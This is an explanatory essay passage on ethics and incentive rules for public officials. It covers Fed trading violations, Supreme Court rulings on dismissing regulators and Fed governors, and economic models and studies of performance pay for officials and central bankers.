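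The investigators confirmed that neither he nor his personal advisers could direct specific trades, and found no evidence that any trade had relied on confidential information. They still held him responsible, because the Board's ethics staff had told Reserve Banks in 2018 that the rules covered managed accounts, and he could have found the violations by reading his statements. For about a year, he had also held more Treasury bonds or notes than the $50,000 limit then in force. After the new policy took effect, he twice made trades that did not match his notices.

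His plan resembled a blind trust but lacked the legal controls that keep the owner of such a trust from learning what it holds. Fed officials have no practical way to set up a real blind trust. According to the FAQs, the Office of Government Ethics had not approved one for any current Board employee, and the Fed understood that the law did not allow one for Reserve Bank employees. The FAQs now state that managed accounts are hard to combine with the policy, because the manager would have to tell the official about each trade at least 45 days ahead. Broad funds are a simpler way to leave the decisions to someone else, since trades inside the fund do not count as the official's own.

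The old rules separated harmless trades from worrying ones poorly. Bostic broke them 154 times but had little chance to use inside knowledge, while Rosengren traded in trusts that owned the kind of assets the Fed was buying and still complied with the blackout rule.

In 2023 the inspector general's office found no formal process for deciding how to punish a Reserve Bank official who broke the rules, and several officials did not know whose job it was. The only guidance in the FAQs is that the consequences depend on how serious the violation was, whether the official intended it and whether it was the first. A governor's tenure is a separate matter, which came before the courts after President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook over her mortgages.

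### A refused waiver and a $100 million sale

Adriana Kugler resigned as a governor in August 2025. Her disclosures showed trades in individual companies' shares in 2024, two years after the policy took effect. She said her husband had made some of them without her knowledge. Ethics officials declined to certify her last report, and the Fed refused her a waiver for investments its rules prohibited.

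Because the policy applies to spouses, an official can break it without knowing. An exception for unknowing violations would be easy to abuse, since outsiders cannot tell what a couple discuss at home. The policy allows waivers for individuals only in "unusual and exigent circumstances" and only after prompt and full disclosure. A single refusal shows that even a governor can be denied a waiver, but not how strictly the Fed applies this test.

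Kevin Warsh, whom Trump chose to succeed Powell as chair, sold more than $100 million of assets in 2026, and a dispute followed over the buyers, whose names were not public. The Fed's policy requires an official's notice to identify the investment, the amount and the dates, but not the buyer.

The omission is harmless for shares on a stock exchange, because the seller receives the market price and normally doesn't know who the buyer is. But a stake in a private fund may have no market price. If a bank pays an official $12 million for a stake worth $10 million, she has received an extra $2 million from a company that her decisions affect. Divestiture would then have created a new conflict of interest, hidden from the public, in place of the visible one it removed.

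### One $10,000 holding under four sets of rules

Suppose four officials each own $10,000 of shares in the same large drug maker. They bought the shares years before taking office, and their families own no others. One official works for the Department of Veterans Affairs and helps choose its drug suppliers. The others are a federal judge, an FDA reviewer who must file a financial disclosure report, and a Fed governor.

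| | May she keep the shares? | May she buy more? | May she do her job while owning them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary official | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to $15,000 in companies bidding for the contract |
| Judge | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in cases where the company is a party |
| FDA reviewer | No | No | She has to sell |
| Fed governor | Yes | No | Yes, she can vote on interest rates |

The ordinary official can help decide whether the drug maker wins a contract, because her holding is below the limit for companies directly involved. The judge would have to withdraw from a lawsuit over the same contract, but her shares in the drug maker make no difference in any other case.

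The FDA reviewer has to sell, but a colleague who does not have to file a disclosure report could normally keep a holding of this size.

The governor faces the most paperwork. She may keep the shares but may not reinvest the dividends in the company. To sell, she must give 45 days' notice and avoid the blackout periods. The Fed's policy sets no upper limit on shares she already owns, so she could keep $10 million of them unless another ethics rule required her to sell.

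The outcomes would be reversed if the judge and the governor owned the drug maker's bonds instead. Under the ruling in Judge Barbier's case, the judge could keep the bonds and hear the company's lawsuit. But the governor would have to sell hers within six months of taking office, because the Fed bans individual bonds outright.

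## Should regulators and central bankers be removable at will?

A Fed governor who has sold her bonds and given notice of every trade can still lose her job over her votes if the president can dismiss her at will. Congress tried to prevent this by letting presidents dismiss governors, and the heads of many regulatory agencies, only for cause. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down this protection at one regulator in *Trump v. Slaughter*, on reasoning that applies to most of the others, but kept it for the Fed in *Trump v. Cook*.

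### A dead commissioner's back pay

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, has five seats with seven-year terms, and no party may hold more than three. A 1914 law allowed the president to dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". William Humphrey, a conservative Republican, was two years into a term when President Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt dismissed him in a letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

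In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with Humphrey's estate. It reasoned that the FTC served Congress and the courts rather than exercising the president's executive power. The commission investigated industries and filled in the details of a general law for Congress, and it heard charges and recommended remedies for the courts. This work called for impartiality, and the Court thought nobody could count on an official to resist a person who could dismiss him at will. Hamilton had made a similar argument about temporary judges. Congress later created dozens of agencies on this pattern.

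Humphrey himself was an awkward example of a neutral expert. In his separate opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch cites a historian's account of Humphrey's close connections with lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. Protection from dismissal doesn't prevent such ties, and it protects compromised officials as much as honest ones.

### The case for letting presidents dismiss regulators

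In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any failing and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and lost six to three.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws and cannot be responsible for those he is unable to dismiss. He cited the debates of 1789, when the First Congress accepted that presidents could remove the heads of departments, and *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a dismissed postmaster in Oregon. Taft, who wrote the *Myers* ruling the year before he wrote *Tumey*, saw no contradiction between requiring judges to be free from temptation and letting the president dismiss executive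 officers at will. In Roberts's view, FTC commissioners are clearly officers the president can dismiss, as the postmaster was.

The argument for removal at will is strongest on accountability to voters. Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, people should know whom to blame "and whom to fire". Suppose a commission bans a common business practice and hundreds of firms close. Voters can hold the president responsible for the ban if he could have dismissed the commissioners. Otherwise, he can truthfully say that he had no control over it, and voters can't remove the commissioners themselves.

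Roberts also denied that protected commissioners are free from politics, arguing that commissioners who need not fear the president become more dependent on Congress. In support, he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and was one of the three dissenters.

The Supreme Court overruled whatever was left of its 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts thought that decision described an agency that no longer existed, if it ever had. Today's FTC administers some 80 statutes, writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies. In 2025 it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. Slaughter's lawyers argued that Congress could protect officials from removal wherever it reasonably thought independence necessary. Roberts replied that Congress could then take the Environmental Protection Agency, or most of the Department of Justice, out of the president's control.

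Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its effects. Congress had given these agencies power to make rules and decide disputes, perhaps because it believed that presidents would not control them, but now presidents will. A company that has offended the White House might escape an investigation by one agency but then face a hostile new rule from a second and prosecution by a third. Congress could take the powers back, but a president who wants to keep them can veto the bill, so in practice Congress would need a two-thirds majority. Gorsuch wants the courts to limit the agencies' powers instead of protecting their officials from removal.

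### Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that stability and the impartial administration of the law matter as well as accountability, and that the Constitution leaves Congress and the president to balance them. They had been creating agencies like the FTC for about 140 years, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this.

She also thought the majority exaggerated how independent these agencies were. A president could already choose the FTC's chair, influence its budget and dismiss a commissioner who neglected her duties. The commission's priorities changed a good deal between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations while the protection was in force. If she is right, the protection delayed a new president's changes but did not prevent them, and voters could still hold him responsible for the agency's general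 direction.

In her account, dismissal at will lets presidents use an agency to reward friends and punish enemies. She cited Senator Daniel Webster, who warned in 1835 that such a power would replace public spirit with flattery and obedience. Justice Joseph Story, also writing in the nineteenth century, feared that the power would keep honourable people out of public service, which resembles Hamilton's argument about recruiting good judges.

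Other safeguards also depend on protection from removal at will. A seven-year term gives little security if the president can end it at any time. The law reserves at least two FTC seats for people outside the largest party on the commission, but a president can now dismiss whoever fills them. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans.

In her dissent in *Slaughter*, Sotomayor conceded that neither she nor the majority could know whether the change would make government better or worse. She saw this as a reason to leave the choice to elected politicians. Roberts did not need to know, because he thought the Constitution already determined the answer. They therefore disagree mainly about who decides, and a study showing that protected regulators do better work would not settle the case for either of them.

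The argument that removal at will lets voters hold the president accountable works best when the results of a decision appear quickly. If a Nuclear Regulatory Commission member refuses a reactor licence, the company and the president are disappointed that week. If she grants one she should have refused, the accident may come thirty years later, under a president who had nothing to do with it. By then, voters will have nobody useful to punish, and until then all the pressure on her will have been to grant licences.

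### Lisa Cook's mortgages

Trump's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs to 2038, raised a different question because this time he gave a cause. In August 2025 Bill Pulte, head of the federal housing finance agency, accused her of mortgage fraud. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026), he alleged that she had declared two homes, in Ann Arbor and Atlanta, as her primary residence. Lenders often give better terms on a primary residence than on a second home. Cook denies any fraud. Her lawyer says she had mostly lived in the Ann Arbor house since 2005, that the Atlanta entry was an "isolated notation", and that she had told the same lender two months earlier that the Atlanta flat was a vacation home.

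Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" on social media and dismissed her days later. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the Fed's 111 years. A district court ordered that she stay in office while she challenged the dismissal, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. The Court refused by five votes to four. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had both voted against Slaughter, joined the three liberal justices.

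The government argued that no court could review the president's finding of cause. If a court could review it, the government said, almost any concern about a governor's conduct or competence would count as cause, but a disagreement over policy would not. It also argued that a judge could not keep the governor in her post during the lawsuit, even if the president had broken the law. Roberts answered that these powers together would make any governor removable at will, at any time and for any reason.

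Cook argued that cause covered only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post, so nothing she had done privately before her appointment could count. The Court rejected this too. It called for "a substantial threshold" without fully defining one. Judges should ask how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and whether it makes her unfit for office or the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement.

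The Court decided the case on procedure. It held that an official with a fixed term and for-cause protection must hear the charges and have a chance to answer them before she loses her job. An exchange of letters is enough, without a trial or a meeting, but she must receive an explanation of the evidence and a deadline for her reply. A social media post linking to a news article included neither.

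The justices did not decide whether Cook had made false statements on a mortgage form before taking office, or whether such statements would justify dismissal. They did not have the mortgage documents. Roberts added in a footnote that the president was free to try again to dismiss her.

Trump soon tried again to remove Cook. CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* (2026) describes a White House letter of 5 August telling her that the president was considering her removal and giving her until 26 August to respond. The letter, apparently written with close attention to the ruling, claimed a "distinct nexus" between trustworthiness in financial matters and the work of a governor. Cook's lawyers called the allegations baseless and the letter a pretext. Prosecutors had not then charged her with any crime, and her original lawsuit had gone back to the lower courts,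 according to Daily Sabah's *Trump mounts new bid to oust Fed Governor Lisa Cook*. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, had told Semafor on the day of the ruling that it remained to be seen how a second attempt would fare.

The meaning of "cause" also affects the Fed's trading rules. A governor whose husband trades without telling her, as Kugler said hers did, has broken a rule closely connected to her job. A president could fairly argue that this meets the half of the test that concerns connection to the job, so her protection would have to come from the other half, the seriousness of the misconduct. Every strict ethics rule creates more small violations, and a president can search through them for a pretext to remove a governor. This is a reason for the Fed to decide in advance which violations are minor, but not a good reason to relax the rules.

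### Why the Fed got an exception

The Supreme Court based the Fed's special treatment mostly on history. In 1790 Hamilton urged Congress to set up a national bank under private direction. If people suspected politicians of manipulating it, he wrote, that would "continually corrode the vitals of the credit of the Bank". The First Bank of the United States (1791) and the Second (1816) were partly government-owned, but their directors answered to private shareholders, not the president. Roberts saw the Fed as their descendant. The Fed sets its own budget, private banks own its regional branches, and representatives of those branches vote on interest rates.

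Jackson set out the economic argument behind this history in her own opinion. Politicians face elections, so they are tempted by low interest rates that bring growth now and inflation later. Investors know this, and if they think governors will cut rates to keep their jobs, they will expect higher inflation and demand higher interest on long-term loans even before any cut. So besides being independent, a central bank needs investors to believe that it is.

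Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, disputed the historical argument. He pointed out that the first two banks did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks, and that the Fed's designers had openly copied European central banks, above all the German Reichsbank. He was the only justice to say that governors wield executive power like any other officials and that the president may dismiss them at will. Justices Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett also dissented, but they objected to the majority saying so much so early in the lawsuit.

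In *Slaughter*, Sotomayor accepted that some work should be free from political interference, but asked why the exception should cover only monetary policy.

Together, Thomas and Sotomayor make the exception for the Fed look fragile. The historical link is specific to the Fed but rather loose, because it compares a commercial bank with some public duties to an agency that can fine people up to $1 million a day. The economic argument is much stronger, but it applies to any decision with early benefits and late harms, such as licensing a reactor. Kavanaugh defended the exception on more practical grounds, as he did not want to risk turmoil in the world economy by leaving the Fed's status open. That explains why a judge might stop where the Court did, but it does not show that the NRC is different in principle.

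### Who can now dismiss whom

| | Length of office | Who can end it early | Rule on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judge | For life, during good behaviour | Congress, by impeachment | May own them, with recusal |
| Fed governor | 14 years | The president, for cause, after notice and a chance to reply; or Congress, by impeachment | May keep most old ones but not buy more |
| NRC commissioner | Fixed term | Probably the president, for any reason; or Congress, by impeachment | Must sell those on the agency's list |

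The entry for the NRC is marked "probably" because the Court ruled only on the FTC. But Sotomayor names the NRC among the agencies now exposed to at-will removal, and licensing reactors seems at least as executive as policing advertisements. The Court expressly left open the position of judges on specialist courts outside Article III, such as the Tax Court.

An NRC commissioner must sell even a single share in Duke Energy in case it sways her, yet a president who wants a reactor approved can threaten to remove her from office, which would cost her her entire salary.

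For the Fed, the staggered terms matter as much as the protection from dismissal. The Board has seven seats with 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years. A president who fills only the seats whose terms expire will choose two governors in four years and needs eight years to choose a majority. Governors who leave early, as Kugler did, speed this up. If presidents could dismiss governors at will, a new president could dismiss the whole Board, which holds a majority of the votes on interest rates, in his first week, though the Senate would still have to confirm the replacements.

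Neither ruling settles what happens to the staff who do most of the technical work. Ordinary civil servants are protected against dismissal, except in jobs that the government classes as policy-making or confidential. Gorsuch noted that in 2026 the government moved "tens of thousands" more positions into this category. Sotomayor feared that the majority's reasoning would eventually apply to everyone else, because even a junior official uses some executive power.

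### Does fear of losing office change decisions?

Roberts wrote in *Cook* that a governor who could lose her job on a pretext would know it, and that the knowledge would affect her votes. Like Taft's "possible temptation", this is a claim about human nature, and researchers have tested versions of it on central banks and elected judges.

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), the classic study by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, scored many countries' central bank laws on criteria such as the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal and the limits on lending to the government. It also measured how often each country changed its governor. Five new governors in twenty years is a turnover of 0.25 a year, or an average tenure of four years. In industrial countries, stronger legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing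 countries, legal independence had little relation to inflation, but high turnover went with high inflation.

The second result suggests that written protection is not enough on its own. An eight-year term set by statute does not protect a governor where presidents routinely force governors out after two years. But the comparison cannot show that dismissals cause inflation. Governments may dismiss governors because inflation is high, or political turmoil may lead to both. Low turnover does not necessarily indicate independence either, since a governor who always obeys the president may keep the job for decades.

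Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon had a better way to isolate the effect of job security in *Accountability and Coercion* (2004). Trial judges in Pennsylvania serve long terms and then face a vote on whether to keep them. Using criminal sentences from the 1990s, Huber and Gordon found that judges gave longer sentences as their next election approached, allowing for the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record. They argue that voters know little about most cases but do hear when an offender who received a light sentence commits another crime, so judges near an election protect themselves by being harsh.

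A judge's general temperament cannot explain this pattern, because the same judge is near an election in some years and far from one in others. The pattern is therefore much stronger evidence than any comparison between countries that insecure tenure changes decisions. It does not show whether the decisions are worse, since a supporter of elected judges could say that voters want long sentences and that judges give too few of them when no election is near. But two people who commit the same crime should not get different sentences because one was sentenced closer to an election, and it is difficult to defend that difference as accountability.

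Neither study covers regulators whom a president can dismiss. Voters evaluate a Pennsylvania judge once a decade with little information, whereas a president can follow an agency closely and act the same day, so the effect on regulators might be larger. But a commissioner with a better-paid job waiting in industry may not mind dismissal very much.

### Pressure that needs no dismissal

President Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the Fed's chair from 1970, in private meetings and phone calls to keep monetary policy loose before the 1972 election. Burns had for-cause protection as a governor throughout, and Nixon never dismissed him, but the Fed's policy was loose anyway.

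In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), the economist Thomas Drechsel used archives to count presidents' personal contacts with Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Because presidents and Fed chairs also have good reasons to talk in a crisis, he used the well-documented Nixon episode to work out what pressure looks like in the data. He found that political pressure raised prices strongly and for a long time, without any clear benefit to economic growth. The method's weakness is that it relies heavily on one episode, from a decade when inflation had several other causes.

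Presidents can also apply pressure in public. In *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (2023), Francesco Bianchi and colleagues compared market bets on future interest rates just before and after tweets in which Trump criticised the Fed during his first term, and found that expected rates fell. Investors evidently thought the criticism might work, though this does not show whether any governor changed her vote.

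Tenure lets an official refuse a president, but she may still give in out of loyalty, hope of reappointment as chair, or dislike of conflict. A criminal referral like Pulte's adds pressure, because a governor loses money and reputation even if she keeps her post. No rule can prevent all of this, but private calls are easier to deal with. Drechsel had to get his list of Fed officials' contacts with the White House from the archives. The Fed could publish a dated list soon after each meeting, much as it now publishes its officials' trades.

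## Paying officials for results instead of a fixed salary

An official with a flat salary and a secure job has no financial reason to favour anyone, but also no financial reason to do the job well. Some economists would rather pay officials for good results. An article from the Cato Institute makes this case for bank examiners, who check whether banks are taking too much risk. Bank executives earn large rewards for making their shareholders richer, which can tempt them to gamble, while examiners earn about the same whether they catch a problem or miss it.

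### Making a job expensive to lose

The Cato article builds on Gary Becker and George Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), which proposed two ways to stop law enforcers from taking bribes. One is to monitor them and pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose income if they were dismissed.

Suppose a factory offers an inspector $10,000 to ignore a violation. She could earn $60,000 a year in another job, and there is one chance in ten that her employer will find out about the bribe and dismiss her. If the government also pays her $60,000, dismissal costs her nothing. Assuming that she cares only about money and keeps the bribe either way, she will refuse it only if

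$$p \times (w - v) \times T > b$$

Here *p* is the chance of dismissal, *w* her government salary, *v* her salary elsewhere, *T* the number of years she expects to stay, and *b* the bribe. With ten years left, she needs a salary of just over $70,000 to stay honest. If better monitoring raised the chance of dismissal to one in two, a little over $62,000 would be enough.

The method becomes very expensive near retirement. With one year left, she would need an extra $100,000. The government could instead promise her a pension that she forfeits if she takes a bribe. Becker and Stigler also considered making enforcers post a bond, a deposit that they lose if they are corrupt, but few junior inspectors have $100,000 to deposit.

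A generous salary meant to keep officials honest is still a fixed salary, so it fits well with for-cause removal. It is less suited to removal at will, because if a president can dismiss a regulator for any reason, a higher salary gives her more to lose by defying him. The extra pay encourages honesty only if she would lose it for corruption but not for disobedience.

Becker and Stigler's other method is to let enforcers keep some or all of what offenders pay. If the factory faces a $50,000 fine and the inspector receives all of it, she will not accept a bribe of less than $50,000, and the factory has no reason to offer more. But the reward also gives her a reason to accuse innocent factories, or to demand money for leaving them alone. The danger is greatest when the person who collects the reward also decides who is guilty, as Mayor Pugh did in North College Hill.

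### A contract for a central banker

A government can pay officials for results only if it can measure those results. Central banking looks promising because official statisticians regularly publish the inflation rate. Carl Walsh's *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) sets out a contract that ties a central banker's rewards to inflation.

The contract is meant to cure a problem called *inflation bias*. Justice Jackson blamed high inflation on politicians who face elections. In Walsh's model, a governor with no election to worry about, who wants exactly what the public wants, still produces too much of it. The standard version starts with a formula for society's loss, which the governor tries to keep as small as possible:

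$$L = (\pi - \pi^*)^2 + \lambda (y - y^* - k)^2$$

A second formula describes what determines the country's output:

$$y = y^* + a(\pi - \pi^e) + e$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L | Society's loss | |
| π | Actual inflation, in per cent a year | |
| π* | The best rate of inflation for society | 2 |
| πᵉ | The inflation that people expect when they agree wages and prices | |
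| y | Output | |
| y* | Normal output, when inflation surprises nobody and there is no shock | |
| k | How far above normal society would like output to be, in per cent | 2 |
| λ | How much society cares about output compared with inflation | 0.5 |
| a | The extra output from each point of unexpected inflation | 1 |
| e | A random shock to output, which averages zero | |

Only unexpected inflation raises output. If prices rise faster than people expected when they agreed wages, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more workers. If they expected the inflation, wages already allow for it, so output doesn't rise.

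Suppose people expect 2 per cent inflation and there is no shock. If the governor delivers 2 per cent, output is normal and the loss is 0.5 × 2² = 2. If she lets inflation rise to 2.67 per cent, output rises by 0.67 per cent and the loss falls to about 1.33. The surprise benefits the public, but people understand her reasoning, so next time they expect 2.67 per cent, and her best choice becomes 2.89. Expectations and inflation keep rising until they reach 3 per cent, where she no longer gains by going higher.

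The general result takes a few lines of algebra. The governor sees the shock before she acts, and she cannot change what people already expect. Substituting the output formula into the loss and setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives her best choice:

$$2(\pi - \pi^*) + 2\lambda a\,[a(\pi - \pi^e) + e - k] = 0$$

Now average this over many years. The shocks average zero. If people make no systematic mistakes, actual inflation equals expected inflation on average, so the surprise term disappears too. What remains is

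$$\pi^e = \pi^* + \lambda a k$$

On average, inflation is therefore λak above the best rate. In the example this is 0.5 × 1 × 2, or one percentage point, which makes inflation 3 per cent instead of 2. The extra inflation brings society no benefit, because output is no higher than normal on average. In a year without shocks the loss is 3, compared with 2 if the governor could convince people that she would deliver 2 per cent.

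Walsh's solution is to charge the governor a penalty for each point of inflation. She now minimises L + *t*π, where *t* is the penalty per point. This adds *t* to the left side of her condition, and average inflation becomes

$$\pi^e = \pi^* + \lambda a k - \frac{t}{2}$$

A penalty of *t* = 2λak removes the bias. In the example, the penalty is 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 2 units of loss per point, and inflation averages 2 per cent.

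A law fixing inflation at 2 per cent would remove the bias too, but the contract leaves the governor free to respond to shocks. Because the penalty for an extra point is the same at any level of inflation, it lowers the average without changing how she reacts to events. With the contract in place, her choice is

$$\pi = \pi^* - \frac{\lambda a}{1 + \lambda a^2}\, e$$

If a shock of −3 hits output, the central banker lets inflation rise to 3 per cent, and output falls by only 2 per cent. The loss is 9, excluding her penalty. Under a strict 2 per cent inflation rule, output would fall by the full 3 per cent and the loss would be 12.5.

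The contract works only if the governor weighs inflation against output as society does, a condition Walsh stresses in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995). If the government hires someone who cares only about inflation (λ = 0), she has no bias for the penalty to offset, so it pushes average inflation down to 1 per cent. A governor who cares twice as much about output as society does would average 3 per cent despite the penalty.

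The government also has to convert "2 units of loss" into money. If the governor would give up $50,000 to spare society one unit of loss, the penalty should be $100,000 per point of inflation. A richer governor might need a much larger penalty, and nobody can look up the right figure before hiring her.

### The work nobody measures

Unlike central bankers, most officials have no published number that captures much of their job. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) shows that a fixed wage can be the better choice even when the employer has good measures of output and workers respond strongly to rewards. The paper addresses why so many employers pay fixed wages when economic theory recommends rewarding output. Economists had usually explained this by workers' dislike of pay that depends on luck.

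Their argument is about jobs with several parts. Imagine a drug reviewer who will work 40 hours a week for a flat salary and does not mind how she divides them between finishing reviews and checking data. Her employer can ask for 20 hours of each, and she has no reason to refuse. If the employer instead pays even a small bonus for each finished review, every hour of checking costs her money, so she stops checking. Real reviewers care about their work, so the change would be less extreme, but a bigger bonus would still shift more hours from checking to finishing reviews.

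A judge paid $200 per closed case would face the same choice. If she spends ten hours on each, she closes four in a 40-hour week and earns $800. At five hours each, she earns $1,600. She could also press the parties to settle, or avoid complicated trials that take a month. Her court's statistics would improve, but some rulings would be badly reasoned, and some of the losers could not afford to appeal them. Despite these problems, the arrangement might satisfy the principle in *Tumey*, because the judge would have no stake in who wins.

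Paying a safety regulator for each approval is worse than paying for each decision, because it rewards approving as well as speed. Suppose one application in ten is for an unsafe product. A careful reviewer gets through 50 applications a year, refuses the five unsafe ones and approves 45. A careless one approves 100 without reading them properly. At $1,000 per approval, the careful reviewer earns $45,000 and the careless one $100,000.

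Paying the same for refusals would raise the careful reviewer's pay to $50,000, which would close very little of the gap. The FDA's proposed bonus for early reviews has the same problem.

It is hard to pay regulators for safety itself, because serious accidents are so rare that most careless regulators will never see one. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year under careful licensing and twice that under careless licensing, and the government pays the regulator a bonus after 30 years without an accident. A careful regulator has a 97 per cent chance of collecting the bonus, and a careless one has a 94 per cent chance. Even a very large bonus would reward luck far more than care, and the regulator would have to wait 30 years for it.

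Multitask theory also explains why fixed salaries and limits on outside work tend to go together. A judge who earns nothing extra for a careful ruling but $2,000 for a speech has a reason to spend less time on rulings and more on speeches. In a footnote to his survey of central bank reforms, Walsh expects jobs with many objectives to combine weak incentives with restrictions on what the employee may do.

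### Promotions at the SEC

Even officials on fixed salaries can usually gain from promotion. Joseph Kalmenovitz's *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (2019) measures how much this incentive matters at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. He matched the personnel records of 1,914 enforcement lawyers with 3,178 civil lawsuits the agency filed between 2002 and 2017.

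For each lawyer, Kalmenovitz divided the top salary in the next grade by her current salary. One promotion could eventually raise the average lawyer's pay by 23 per cent. He then compared lawyers in the same year, office and grade. They were competing for the same higher salary, so those who earned less had more to gain. These lower-paid lawyers were more likely to file lawsuits, even though they tended to have less experience, which should have meant fewer lawsuits.

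A lawyer at the 10th percentile of the range could gain about 4 per cent from promotion, and one at the 90th percentile about 33 per cent. In the main estimates, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile raised the chance of filing at least one lawsuit in a year by 5 percentage points, from an average of about 35 per cent. In a comparison of whole grades within offices instead of individuals, the increase was 11 points, from an average of about 74 per cent.

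The SEC did not set salaries at random, so lawyers with more to gain from promotion might have differed in other ways. Kalmenovitz's best answer to this problem uses a 2002 change in the pay scale, when the agency raised every salary by 6 per cent and then rounded it up to the next step on a new scale. For a lawyer earning $114,679, the raise brought her salary to $121,560 and rounding brought it to $122,399. The $839 added by rounding had nothing to do with her ability, but it slightly reduced what she could gain from promotion.

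Among the 301 lawyers he could study this way, promotion incentives had a much larger effect than in the main estimates. A typical difference in incentives (one standard deviation) changed the chance of filing a lawsuit by 17 to 19 percentage points. This figure deserves less trust than the smaller ones because the method extrapolates a long way from the effects of a small sum. The rounding averaged only $914, about half a per cent of a typical salary. Kalmenovitz himself asks readers to be cautious about the result.

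He also looked for the distortion that Holmstrom and Milgrom predict. If promotion rewarded filing many lawsuits, ambitious lawyers should have picked easy ones. Instead, stronger incentives were associated with more defendants, more allegations of fraud, more lawsuits connected to criminal charges and tougher settlements.

This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the multitask argument, but the study's data include only what the SEC publishes. If a lawyer investigates a company for a year and correctly decides that it did nothing wrong, that work doesn't appear in the data. If stronger incentives made her sue anyway, the lawsuit would count as more enforcement. The SEC also has no formula for promotion. A supervisor who knows the work can refuse to promote a lawyer who files weak cases, so we can't infer much from the results about what would happen if the agency paid $5,000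 per lawsuit.

Jobs outside government matter to regulators too. Officials face tighter limits on work after government once their base salary passes a threshold. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) examined payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found an unusual number of salaries just below that threshold. The pattern was concentrated in agencies with broad regulatory powers and suggests that some officials accept lower pay to keep a private career open. According to LeBow College of Business' summary of the paper, the researchers estimate that lifting all the limits would make regulators almost 3 per cent more lenient.

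### The inflation bonus New Zealand rejected

New Zealand has come closer than most countries to adopting Walsh's contract. Its Reserve Bank Act of 1989 gave the central bank the single goal of stable prices. The finance minister and the governor signed a public agreement that defined this goal, initially as inflation between 0 and 2 per cent. The governor alone decided how to meet it, and the government could dismiss him for "inadequate performance".

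Donald Brash, the governor at the time, told David Levy in *Interview with Donald Brash* (1999) that the reformers had considered linking his pay to inflation as well. They dropped the idea because bringing inflation down usually raises unemployment for a time, and the government might have had to pay Brash "a great six-figure bonus" just as unemployment peaked. Many people nevertheless believed that his pay was linked to inflation, including the writer of a French national exam question.

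Brash describes this as a matter of public relations, but a worker who lost her job because of high interest rates would have had good reason to wonder whether the governor had raised them for the money. According to Parrillo, the same distrust led American legislators to abolish bounties.

Instead, the minister set Brash's pay on the advice of the bank's outside directors, at rates comparable to the private sector. Inflation exceeded the limit in the year to June 1995, at 2.2 per cent, and reached 2.4 per cent in 1996. The directors recommended lower pay than they might otherwise have done, so the bank's results affected his income through their judgement rather than a formula.

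Judgement mattered because some of the overshoot in 1995 came from bad weather, which had raised fruit and vegetable prices by about 40 per cent in a month. No change in interest rates could have offset this in the six weeks before the inflation figure was due. When the minister publicly asked the directors whether Brash's performance had been adequate, they considered how he had made his decisions as well as the inflation figure, and he kept his job.

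The government could write exceptions for bad weather into a pay formula, and the New Zealand agreement did allow for natural disasters and changes in sales taxes. But every exception gives the governor another possible excuse for missing the target. Walsh noted in 1995 that the bank was forecasting inflation above 3 per cent on the ordinary index, but only 1.9 per cent on its own measure of "underlying" inflation, just inside the limit. He took the bank's efforts to redefine the measure as a sign that it could get round the Act's safeguards. A governor who stood to lose $100,000 for each point of inflation would have had an even stronger reason to prefer the lower measure.

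Walsh also asks whether the government would keep its side of the contract. If ministers cannot keep a promise of low inflation, it is not obvious why they would keep a promise to penalise the governor for high inflation. Shortly before an election, they might welcome the extra growth and quietly waive the penalty. Walsh answers that a government finds it harder to change a law than a policy, especially if it has to do so in public. New Zealand's system worked this way in 1996, when a new coalition wanted a looser inflation target and had to announce the change to 0 to 3 per cent openly.

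A government can also get much of the benefit without performance pay. In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Lars Svensson showed that a suitable inflation target can have the same effect as Walsh's penalty. In the worked example, the government would tell the governor to aim for 1 per cent. Her bias would add one percentage point, so inflation would average the 2 per cent that society wanted. She has to take the target seriously, but nobody has to work out how large a financial penalty would change her decisions.

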